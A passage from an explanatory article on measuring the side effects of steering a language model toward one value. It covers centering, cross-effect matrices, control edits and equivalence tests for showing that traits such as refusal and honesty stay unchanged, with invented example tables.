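On Qwen, the two groups of methods had fairly similar gains on the target but very different correlations with the circle. One output-optimized method gained 9.6 points with a correlation of 0.11, while a method built from activation differences gained 9.4 points with a correlation of 0.40. A developer who saw only the target scores would have missed this difference. The target gains were less similar on Llama, where three of the four activation-difference methods gained at least 17.6 points, more than twice as much as any output-optimized method.

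The best result, a correlation of 0.51, is for the similarity of vectors inside the model, not for the table of side effects. Even there, the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too low because it treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 20 vectors. The gap between the two groups of methods is better evidence, because it persisted when the researchers drew new items and when they paraphrased the old ones.

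These figures are for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33. An advice model is normally instruction-tuned, so the company should expect the circle to fit it less well.

The transfer table is closer to what the company needs, but it is noisy. Each value has only 20 test questions, a tenth of its 200 items, so one changed answer moves a cell by five percentage points. Averages over all cells at the same distance are more reliable than any single cell. Abootorabi and colleagues also report that a vector set's fit to the circle predicts its side effects better than its success on the target does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the correlation with their main transfer score was 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for target success, a difference small enough that it could easily be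 chance.

A second steering study gives weaker evidence that traits shift together in models as they correlate in people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to 16 scales for traits such as empathy, mood, loneliness and personality. They gave models each student's answers to one questionnaire and found the activation direction associated with high scores on each scale. They then steered along each of the 16 directions, measured how the model's answers shifted on all 16 scales, and compared these shifts with the correlations among the students.

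In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between the centered steering table and the human one was 0.28 (p = 0.009). The p-value comes from repeatedly shuffling the labels of one table, which accounts for the overlap between pairs. A separate run with directions from contrasting examples gave 0.14 (p = 0.216). That run compared only 36 pairs of traits instead of 120, because it covered nine directions, so its null result is weak evidence that the pattern is absent. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory. The result bears on whether steering can follow a human pattern at all, but not on Schwartz's circle, because the traits they used are not Schwartz's values.

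### What two-way centering hides

Both studies centered their steering tables before testing them, one against the circle's predictions and the other against the students' correlations. Some edits are strong and raise many scores, which lifts a whole row. Some traits rise easily under any edit, which lifts a whole column. Two-way centering removes both effects:

centered value = cell - row mean - column mean + overall mean

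Suppose the company tries three edits and measures three values, with these invented changes in points:

| Edit | Self-direction | Benevolence | Security | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 20 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Benevolence | 10 | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| Security | 6 | 6 | 21 | 11 |
| Column mean | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

For the effect of the self-direction edit on security, the calculation is 8 - 13 - 12 + 12 = -5. The whole table becomes:

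| Edit | Self-direction | Benevolence | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 7 | -2 | -5 |
| Benevolence | -2 | 7 | -5 |
| Security | -5 | -5 | 10 |

In the centered table, each edit has its largest effect on its own target, and self-direction and security have negative values, as expected of opposites on the circle. However, the self-direction edit raised security by 8 points. The -5 means only that security rose less than expected from the size of the edit and the trait's average. If the company had predicted that security would fall, the prediction was wrong, but the centered table doesn't show that.

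Centering removes the information needed to tell whether a value rose or fell. If every cell of the first table were 15 lower, the centered table would be the same, but the self-direction edit would have changed the three values by 5, -4 and -7, so security would really have fallen.

Centering is still a fair way to test the circle, because the circle is a theory about the priority of one value relative to others. It can also reveal a specific pattern that a general rise would hide, such as when a judge scores every edited model higher because it is friendlier. But users deal with the model's actual behavior. If every edit makes the model more willing to endorse whatever a question proposes, centering removes that shared rise, which is the side effect the company most needs to find.

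In the steering-geometry study, steering toward one value could plausibly have raised all of them. The vectors contrast value-expressing answers with neutral ones, so they aren't built to push opposing values down. The value-expressing answers also mostly support a proposal, while the neutral ones, written by language models, often object to it. All 20 vectors could therefore share a preference for supportive answers. Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering with the better-aligned methods suppresses opposing values, but their transfer scores all come from the centered table. These scores show that opposing values did worse than compatible ones, which could be true even if every value rose.

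Raw changes can provide the missing evidence. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model and tested it on text-based games that score power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering toward power raised both scores, and steering toward benevolence, on the other side of the circle, lowered both.

The company should therefore publish the raw rows next to any centered table and check its predictions against them. To compare edits of different strength, it can follow Chen and Shen and divide each side effect by the size of the gain on the target. In the example, security rose 0.4 points for every point of self-direction (8/20). This ratio keeps the sign of the change, but it becomes unreliable when the gain on the target is close to zero.

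### Whether human values are the right standard

Some researchers doubt that a theory of human values should set expectations for a model. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, looked at how values are structured in the models' own answers. They gave two small models 101 role settings and boosted 25 internal features one at a time, scoring the answers on 17 values. A causal discovery algorithm turned the scores into a graph with arrows from one value to those it influences. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a reference graph from Schwartz's theory and common sense.

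They then tested both graphs on new roles and questions. When a value changed, the values downstream of it in a good graph should have changed too, and the others should not. The table gives the share that changed:

| Model and intervention | Own graph: downstream | Own graph: others | Reference graph: downstream | Reference graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, role | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
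| Gemma-2B, feature | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B, role | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-8B, feature | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The models' own graphs predicted which values would change better than the reference graph did every time. In all four settings, the values that the reference graph marked as downstream changed less often than the rest. But even the models' own graphs were poor at predicting which values would stay the same, since about half of the values that should not have changed did.

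Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs from that of humans. The comparison is weaker than this suggests, because the "human" graph is GPT-4o's interpretation of a theory and contains no human data. The 17 dimensions include social cynicism and anxiety disorder, which are not on Schwartz's circle. The test also counts any change in a score, up or down, whereas the circle's main predictions are about which way a score moves.

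Other evidence is mixed. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that values from the same group had similar vectors, as Schwartz's theory would suggest, but some opposed values did too, including security and self-direction. Those two are the company's own pair, which is a reason to measure security even if the theory seems to settle how it will change. But similar vectors don't prove that the two values will change together in behavior. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) found that models reproduced the circular pattern and correlated highly with human data when prompts told them which values to hold, but an edited model will have no such prompts.

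*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five value dimensions for language models and correlates them with Schwartz's ten values. One of the five, rationality, correlates with none of the ten at 0.5 or above, which the researchers take as a sign of divergence from humans. But risk-taking correlates at 0.60 with self-direction, -0.78 with security and -0.72 with conformity, much as Schwartz's circle would suggest. Because models that favor self-direction also tend to favor risk, the company should include risk-taking in its list of measured traits, probably under "should stay".

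The objection is right that a model doesn't have to resemble people, so an edit isn't defective just because it departs from the circle. The circle is useful for choosing which traits to measure and making first guesses about which will move. The company can improve those guesses by making trial edits and seeing which traits move along with self-direction. It can then write its final list before testing the real edit on new prompts.

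However, predicting a side effect more accurately doesn't make it acceptable. If the trial edits show that health warnings decline whenever self-direction rises, the warnings still belong under "should stay".

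## Measuring every trait under every edit

Once the company has tested its measures and written down its predictions, it can run the edit and measure the shift in each trait's score. A shift is the score after the edit minus the score before, for the same model on the same prompts. These shifts differ from the entries in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which are correlations across many advisers.

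Subtracting the score before the edit from the score after it removes some errors. If a judge rates every reply five points too high for honesty, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the edit changes whatever misleads the judge, for instance by making replies friendlier.

A cross-effect matrix is a table of the shifts, with a row for each edit and a column for each measured trait. Each cell gives the change the edit causes in the trait. One row is for the company's own edit, and the others are for edits it makes for comparison. The matrix has counterparts to both of Campbell and Fiske's kinds of evidence. For convergent validity, different methods should show a similar change in the target trait. For discriminant validity, the traits listed under "should stay" should not change.

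### Manipulations that change several things at once

Psychologists face this problem when they try to put people into a particular state of mind. An experimenter who insults volunteers to study anger has to show that the insult made them angry without also making them sad (example adapted from VCU News' *An untested foundation?*). A manipulation check tests whether the intended state changed, and a confounding check tests whether anything else changed that could explain the results.

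Researchers have long checked whether a manipulation changed its target more often than whether it changed anything else. *Checking the Success of Manipulations in Marketing Experiments* (Perdue and Summers, 1986) reviewed 34 experiments from a leading marketing journal. Most researchers knew about manipulation checks, but few looked systematically for confounding. Three decades later, many social psychologists skipped both checks. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2021) coded 348 manipulations from one journal's 2017 issues. Researchers had invented the vast majority for a single study, and about two fifths had no support beyond looking reasonable. Chester told VCU News that such manipulations may still be valid, but that nobody has the evidence to know. Among other remedies, Chester and Lasko recommend estimating each manipulation's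 effects on several related constructs, which amounts to filling in a row of a cross-effect matrix.

A steering vector made from contrasting examples can change more than the intended trait if the examples also differ in other ways. Psychology experiments on personal control have the same weakness. Experimenters often ask one group to recall an event they controlled and another group to recall one they didn't. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) analyzed hundreds of these memories and then ran an experiment with 506 people. The groups' memories differed in emotionality as well as in control, so emotion could explain any later difference in the groups' beliefs. Bukowski and colleagues suggest that poorly understood manipulations may be one reason other researchers failed to replicate several findings about loss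 of control.

Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several variables at once. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that psychological interventions are likely to be fat-handed and also "soft", which roughly means they influence a variable without fixing its value. He adds that psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only for groups, and that findings about groups don't establish what causes what in an individual.

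A company with a language model doesn't have this last problem, because it can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the edit. But its edit can still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes traits other than the intended one. The company knows exactly which numbers it added and at which layer, but it can't tell from this which traits will change.

The matrix also cannot show how a side effect came about. If honesty falls, the edit may have reduced it directly or by raising self-direction. Either way, users get less honest advice, so the fall counts against selectivity unless the company declared it in advance.

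Some experimenters check for spillover and then dismiss it. *Relation- and Task-Oriented Roles as Antecedents of Ethical Leadership* describes an experiment that varied how much a leader attended to relationships and, separately, to tasks. The relationship manipulation strongly affected participants' ratings of how relationship-oriented the leader was (a partial eta squared of 0.81, on a measure of explained variance that runs from 0 to 1). The task manipulation affected those ratings slightly (0.05). The paper treats this spillover as harmless because the intended effect was over 16 times larger.

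That may be good enough for an experiment on leadership, but it's too lenient for a value edit. Suppose an edit raised self-direction by 64 points and lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4. The ratio would again be 16, but the model would help with more harmful requests than before. The company needs a limit on the side effect itself, however large the gain on the target.

*Making inferential leaps* (2022) argues that a manipulation should change the intended construct "and only that construct". It says manipulation checks are at best uninformative and that researchers should assess specificity instead. Only the advice about specificity applies to value edits. A psychologist usually manipulates a state to learn what it causes, while the company wants more self-direction for its own sake, so it has to measure whether self-direction increased.

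### Choosing prompts and strengths

The company first needs prompts that can reveal each trait. Asking how long a tardigrade is, for example, gives a model no reason to refuse. Ong and colleagues, whose study of 67 behaviors follows most of the procedure described here, used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing, and borderline-harmful requests, such as how attackers try stolen passwords on other sites. Each prompt was meant to give the model an opportunity to show a behavior without naming that behavior. The company could combine letters about careers, dangerous requests, and messages from users who insist on a false date, and give the whole collection to the model under every edit.

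Ong and colleagues also screened their prompt sets in a trial run. They kept a set only if steering a behavior changed that behavior's score at least 1.5 times as much as it changed any other behavior's score. This rule makes side effects harder to find, so the many they still found are stronger evidence that steering has side effects. A company trying to prove that its edit is selective should not copy the rule, because it would discard the prompts on which the edit looked worst.

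Next, the company has to find out how strong the edit can be before the text breaks down. A model steered too strongly repeats itself or writes nonsense, and a judge's score for nonsense isn't evidence about values. For each steering direction, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of strengths at which every sampled answer passed two tests. One test limited repetition, and the other limited the rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, to 20%. They had already run three directions in one model at 2.5 times the limit they later measured, and they warn that those effects may be inflated.

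Text can stay readable while many of its features change. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) steered three models on 11 dispositions, such as seeking wealth or condoning physical force, and scored the answers on 15 features, including formality, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. Of the 495 tests, 424 (86%) showed a significant change. Perplexity's correlation with any feature never exceeded 0.38, so a developer who monitored only perplexity would have missed most of these changes. With 300 to 1,000 questions in each dataset, even a small shift can be significant, so the 86% shows that changes were widespread but not that they were large.

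The company should apply the edit at several strengths within the safe range. Ong and colleagues used five evenly spaced strengths and generated four answers at each, giving 20 answers per prompt. For each prompt and behavior, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

slope = Σ(α - ᾱ)s / Σ(α - ᾱ)²

Here α is the strength, ᾱ is the average strength, s is the judge's score, and the sums run over all 20 answers. If the strengths are -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average self-direction scores on one prompt are 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1, the slope is 2.7/10, or 0.27 points per unit of strength. The fitted score rises by 1.08 points over the four-unit range.

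Each cell of their matrix is the average slope across the 96 prompts. The spread of the slopes shows how uncertain that average is. To compare behaviors with different safe ranges, they multiplied each average slope by the width of that behavior's safe range, as in the last step of the example.

A straight-line fit can miss a sudden change. Tests rejected a linear fit in 12% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Ong and colleagues describe the curvature as real but small. Refusal could still hold steady at low strengths and collapse near the top of the range, so the company should check the scores at each strength as well as the slope.

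The same approach works for edits that change the weights. The company can multiply a weight edit by different factors, or test versions of a fine-tuned model saved at different points in training.

### Three methods and three kinds of control

The company should measure every trait by at least three methods: a questionnaire, judged answers and task choices. If it measures the target trait in three ways but the other traits in only one, it could miss a side effect that the single method can't detect.

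It should also start a new conversation for each measurement. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* warns that in experiments on people, a manipulation check can influence whatever the researcher measures next. A new conversation prevents this in a model without a memory feature, because nothing carries over from earlier conversations.

Even a long list of traits covers only the changes somebody thought to look for. To find others, Adarsh and colleagues showed a judge 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and asked it to describe the differences in its own words. The judge gave 1,028 suggestions, many of them redundant. A person reduced these to 26 features, 15 of which passed a comparison with human ratings. The company could do the same with a sample of answers from trial edits and add what it finds to its list before the final test.

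The company then needs other edits for comparison. A random control edit is the same size as the real one but points in a random direction, so it shows the effect of disturbing the model in no particular direction. The company should make several, since any one of them could be unusual. This is the easiest control to pass, because a random direction has little in common with the directions that matter to the model's behavior, so almost any meaningful edit will have a larger effect. A larger effect than the random edits shows that the real edit did something specific, but it may not have changed self-direction.

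Edits of other values are a stricter comparison. If an edit toward benevolence lowers refusal as much as the edit toward self-direction does, the drop in refusal probably has little to do with self-direction. Some traits seem to change no matter which value is edited. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the measured behavior alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of the changes, while the steered behavior alone explained 5% to 15%.

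The last control is a plain prompt that asks for the same change, such as an instruction to give more weight to what the user wants. If the prompt raises self-direction as much as the edit does but does not reduce refusal, then self-direction can increase without a loss of refusal. The company should compare the prompt and the edit at equal gains in self-direction, because an edit's side effects tend to grow with its effect on the target trait.

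The company's matrix has ten rows: the real edit, five random edits, three edits of other values and the prompt. With 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt for each row, the matrix requires 19,200 answers, plus the questionnaires and task choices. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers for each model because they steered many behaviors.

### Three edits with the same questionnaire score

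Suppose the company tries three versions of its edit, X, Y and Z. The table gives invented score changes, in points on 100-point scales, for each version at the strength the company plans to use. Honesty in the table is the same trait as truthfulness in the company's list of predictions.

| Edit | Trait | Questionnaire | Judged answers | Task choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Self-direction | +20 | +17 | +15 |
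| X | Conformity | -9 | -8 | -6 |
| X | Honesty | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| X | Refusal of harmful requests | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| Y | Self-direction | +20 | +18 | +14 |
| Y | Conformity | -12 | -13 | -11 |
| Y | Honesty | -8 | -9 | -7 |
| Y | Refusal of harmful requests | -14 | -15 | -12 |
| Z | Self-direction | +20 | +2 | 0 |

All three edits raise the questionnaire score for self-direction by 20 points, so a company that used only this measure would think them equally good.

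Edit X looks selective. Self-direction rose on all three measures, and conformity fell, as the company had predicted. Honesty and refusal changed by at most one point, in no consistent direction. Whether a one-point change counts as no change depends on the margin the company set beforehand and on how noisy its measures are.

Edit Y is not selective, although it raised self-direction by the same average as X, 17.3 points. It also lowered honesty by an average of 8 points and refusal by almost 14, and neither was supposed to change. Refusal even fell further than conformity, which the company wanted to reduce. The agreement between methods strengthens the evidence against Y. A fall in honesty on the questionnaire alone might be a quirk of the questionnaire, but honesty also fell in the model's advice and choices. The pattern is consistent with a broad loosening, though these four traits are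 too few to establish one.

Edit Z changed the questionnaire answers and almost nothing else. The edited model describes itself as encouraging independence, but it gives the student who wants to study design much the same advice as before. If we found no side effects in the model's advice or choices, that would not be evidence that Z is selective, because an edit that barely affects behavior is unlikely to cause side effects there anyway.

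The company shouldn't draw strong conclusions from the decline from +20 to +15 across X's three measures, because a point on a questionnaire and a point on a choice task are different units. To compare the changes, the company can divide each one by that measure's standard deviation across the 200 advisers it used to validate its measures.

Edit X also needs to be compared with the control rows. If random edits of the same size also lowered conformity by about 8 points, the fall under X would no longer support the company's prediction. If the plain prompt produced the same four changes as X, the edit would still be selective, but the company could have got the same result with the prompt alone.

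### How often steering changes other behaviors

Edits as clean as X seem to be uncommon in practice. Ong and colleagues built their matrix for three fairly small models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made a steering direction for each of 67 behaviors from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and counted it as valid only if steering along it reliably changed that behavior in the intended way. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 directions were valid, respectively. The behaviors they couldn't steer stayed in the matrix as possible side effects.

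After correction for the thousands of tests, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's four-point scale, over the full range of steering strengths, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative, or how readily it volunteers unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Some edits were also much more selective than others. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

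Disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the side effects. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median side effect. However, this control covered six cells with one random seed, while the main analysis tested more than 3,000 cells per model. The control is good evidence that disturbance doesn't usually produce effects this large, but a few behaviors could still be unusually easy to disturb.

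The side effects were also fairly reproducible. When the researchers rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the effects ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

The judge is a weaker part of the method. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings a language model had drafted. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores reached the team's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviors, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. The close agreement between the two LLM judges doesn't make up for this. The matrix also contains no questionnaires or task choices to compare with the judged answers.

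Most of the 67 behaviors are habits of answering, such as using analogies, rather than values, so the range of 33% to 50% is not an estimate for value edits. Adarsh and colleagues steered dispositions that are closer to values and also found widespread changes, but in features of the writing.

Averaging over all 96 prompts can hide a change confined to a few of them. If steering lowered refusal by 0.6 points on the 16 borderline-harmful requests and nowhere else, the cell's average would fall by only 0.1, which is about the smallest effect the design can detect. The company should report refusal separately for the requests the model might refuse.

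The effect of steering one trait on a second also poorly predicts the effect of steering the second on the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The company therefore can't infer its self-direction edit's effect on refusal from an experiment that steered refusal. The similarity between two steering directions can't predict these opposite effects either, because it is the same whichever trait is steered.

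### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. At one end, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds explanations in steps, while at the other it writes punchier text and answers only what the user asked. Much of what looks like dozens of separate side effects is therefore the model becoming more elaborate or more terse.

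Answer length alone does not explain the main pattern, although steering directions that belong to it do tend to change the length of the answers. Ong and colleagues tested this in two ways, in case the judge was giving longer answers higher scores. First, a model based on response length explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects. Second, they estimated how the judge's scores vary with length in unsteered answers and removed that influence from all the scores. The main pattern then explained 71% to 76% of the variance, a larger share than before.

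The same 67 behaviors varied much more independently in unsteered answers, where the largest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. The judge could thus score the behaviors as largely separate in ordinary text, but steering moved many of them together. A company that validated its measures only on unedited models would not have seen this.

The advice model could easily be affected, because its edited reply to the student is more elaborate than the old one and a judge might score the added questions and options as self-direction. The company can test for this by adding another control, an edit that makes answers more elaborate. If that edit raises the self-direction score nearly as much as the real one does, the score is poor evidence that the model gives more weight to what the student wants. Task choices with preset scores should be less vulnerable, because the model picks an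 option instead of writing a longer reply.

Elaboration does not explain every side effect, since about half of the significant ones stayed largely the same after the researchers removed the main pattern. Most of the effects on safety behaviors such as refusal lay outside that pattern in the two Gemma models but within it in Qwen2.5-7B. If the company corrected its scores for elaboration, it could therefore hide much of a real fall in refusal in one model and little of it in another. As with centering, it should publish the raw change in refusal next to any corrected score.

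## How small a change counts as no change

Edit X changed the model's scores on the company's honesty tests by at most one point out of 100. Before the company can call that no change, it has to decide how large a change would matter and then show that the true change is smaller. Researchers often skip both steps, run an ordinary significance test, and conclude from a nonsignificant result that nothing changed.

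A non-significant change in a trait doesn't show that the trait stayed the same. Suppose a company tests its edit on 25 harmful requests, and a judge scores the model's refusal of each from 1 to 4. The average score falls by 0.15 points, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 across requests. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15, so the fall isn't significant. But the 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of true changes that fit the data, runs from -0.32 to +0.02, so the true fall may be about twice the measured one. Fewer requests would widen the interval, so a company that wants a non-significant result can get one by testing less.

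Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) looked at 108 articles in a social psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

A developer could make the same mistake with the study of 67 behaviors. Ong and colleagues treated every effect that failed their significance test as zero. This suits their aim of forecasting side effects, because it keeps them from counting noise as one. But the smallest change their design could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale. They would usually count a measured change of 0.07 as zero, even though a true change above 0.1 would still fit the data. To claim that a trait didn't change, a developer needs the original estimate and its confidence interval.

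### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the trait did change, and the company needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The company first sets an equivalence margin, the largest change it will count as no change. It then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and the other to rule out a fall that large. The trait passes only if the company can rule out both.

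This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end. The risk of wrongly passing a trait is still at most 5%, since the true change can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

Lakens combines this test with the ordinary one, which gives four possible outcomes. Here are invented results for the company, with a margin of 0.1 points in either direction:

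| Trait | Measured change | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | -0.01 | -0.05 to +0.03 | No | Yes |
| Benevolence | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | -0.15 | -0.19 to -0.11 | Yes | No |
| Health warnings | -0.05 | -0.12 to +0.02 | No | No |

Truthfulness and benevolence pass, and refusal fails. Benevolence rose, but by less than the company had decided would matter. The result for health warnings is inconclusive, and the company needs more prompts to tell whether they changed by more than the margin. An ordinary significance test would have put health warnings in the same group as truthfulness.

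### Choosing the margin

The best basis for a margin is the harm a change would do. If the model receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month, a fall of one percentage point in its refusal rate means 100 more harmful answers. The company can decide how many more it would tolerate and calculate the margin from that number. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, likewise base the margin on the intended use and state it in the units of the quantity being compared.

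Judge scores are harder to translate into harm, because 0.1 points on a four-point scale has no obvious meaning for users. The company could show people sets of answers with slightly different average scores and find the smallest difference they would object to. The margin can differ by trait and by direction. Losing health warnings is worse than gaining a few unnecessary ones, so the company might allow the warning score to rise by 0.15 but fall by only 0.05.

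Some researchers base the margin on how much their measurements vary. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses a margin of twice the 0.015 tolerance observed in its own data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. The company could run the unedited model several times and measure how much its scores vary. For a fine-tuned edit, it could repeat the training with a different random seed.

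Basing the margin on the spread between runs shows which differences are ordinary, but it also gives the noisiest measures the widest margins. A drop in the refusal rate could be smaller than that spread and still result in harmful answers every day.

A third option is to set the margin as a fraction of the target effect. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allows differences of 5 percentage points because the main effect was 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. For a value edit, this approach has the same flaw as the ratio in the leadership experiment, because a stronger edit would be allowed larger side effects.

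I would therefore start from harm, and use the other two approaches only to check whether the resulting margin is realistic.

The company should state its margins in raw points rather than standard deviations. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a common rule of thumb that differences below half a standard deviation don't matter in practice. On its five-point scale, that rule would have given a margin of 0.44 points, but the study used a stricter 0.25. A margin in standard deviations also grows when scores become more variable, so an edit that made the model's refusals erratic could widen the margin meant to detect that change.

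### Fixing the margin in advance

The company has to fix the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose a margin wide enough for any trait to pass. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, give the example of an interval from -0.2 to 0.5, which passes if the researcher then chooses a margin of 0.51.

Even without such fitting, the choice of margin can determine whether models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares variants of a language model that differ in how they route text to parts of the network. Five of 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the models' prediction error, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03.

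Developers rarely state a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performs about as well as the original. None included a numerical margin set in advance.

A margin set early can still be unreasonable. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran that met their goal of showing it was at most two percentage points worse than the standard drug at preventing strokes and other clots. Advisers to the US drug regulator later judged that margin too generous, and the regulator refused approval partly for this reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage.

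Koobs and Koning (2026) argue against pass-or-fail tests in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* because researchers can rarely justify a particular margin. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support at a confidence level chosen in advance. For truthfulness in the table above, this margin is about 0.05 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such limits, but interprets them as showing which effects the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. When one limit was 0.427 standard deviations, the study called the result inconclusive.

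The company needs to fix a margin in advance to claim that its edit was selective, because it can calculate a limit afterward however large the change is. It should also publish the limit. A clinic that wants to use the model may need a stricter standard than a career service, and can check the limit against its own standard.

### How many prompts the test needs

The company can calculate the number of prompts before it runs the test:

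n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / m²

Here s is the standard deviation of the change across prompts, which the company can estimate from a small trial, and m is the margin. The value z₁ is 1.645, for a one-sided test at 5%, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability that the trait passes if it didn't change. With 80% power, an unchanged trait fails 20% of the time. Half of these failures occur because the estimate is too high and half because it is too low, so z₂ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time, or 1.282.

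With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, the calculation is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5² / 0.1² ≈ 214

The 96 prompts in the company's earlier plan would give a power of only about 25%. With fewer than about 70 prompts, the trait could not pass even if the measured change were exactly zero, because the interval would be wider than the margin.

The number of prompts rises steeply as the margin shrinks or the number of tests grows. These figures assume the same standard deviation of 0.5 throughout:

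| Claim | Margin | True change | Probability of passing | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trait stayed | 0.1 | 0 | 80% | 214 |
| One trait stayed | 0.05 | 0 | 80% | About 860 |
| One trait stayed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 80% | About 620 |
| 20 traits all stayed | 0.1 | 0 | 90% | About 490 |
| 20 traits all stayed, on three measures each | 0.1 | 0 | 90% | About 570 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A small true change also raises that number, even when the change is well inside the margin. If the trait's true change were 0.05 points, it would pass a test with 214 prompts only about 42% of the time.

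For 20 traits, 80% power per test is far too low. If the tests were independent, even a perfectly selective edit would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). To pass all of them 90% of the time, the company needs about 99.5% power for each one (0.9 to the power of 1/20). This raises z₂ to about 2.79 and the number of prompts to about 490. Roughly the same number is enough if the traits are related, because with a 0.5% failure rate per test, the chance that at least one of the 20 fails is at most about 10%.

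Singh shows that for yes-or-no scores, such as whether the model refused, the standard deviation depends on the share of answers that changed, in either direction. If the edit changed the outcome for 10% of requests, the standard deviation would be about √0.10, or 0.32, and the company would need about 2,140 requests for a margin of two percentage points.

Singh's tables give smaller sample sizes because they use 0.84 instead of 1.282, and 0.84 is too low when a test can fail on either side. If the true difference is zero, tests with those sample sizes have about 60% power, not the stated 80%.

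### Claims about all traits and claims about some

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, but the company doesn't need to if it claims that all 20 traits stayed within their margins. Suppose the edit reduced refusal by more than the margin and changed nothing else. The company would make a false claim only if refusal passed its test, and the probability of that is at most 5%. The other 19 tests can't raise this risk, because the company must pass them too before it can make the claim. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, rely on the same result in drug research, where a generic drug may have to match the original on several measures.

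The company does need a correction if it wants to name the traits that changed. If none of the 20 traits changed, 20 independent significance tests at 5% would still produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects a study reports as real.

The company also needs to correct for the number of tests if three traits fail and it claims only that the other 17 stayed the same. It would be choosing its claims after seeing the results, and each of the 17 could have passed by mistake. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends stating in advance which tests belong together and how the researchers will correct for the number of tests.

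Combining all traits into one score would avoid the multiple tests, but it could hide the most important result. If refusal fell by 0.6 points and the other 19 traits stayed the same, the average change would be only 0.03. Boulaguiem and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated overall measure of distance can dilute a single large change in the same way.

### Results that look stable but aren't

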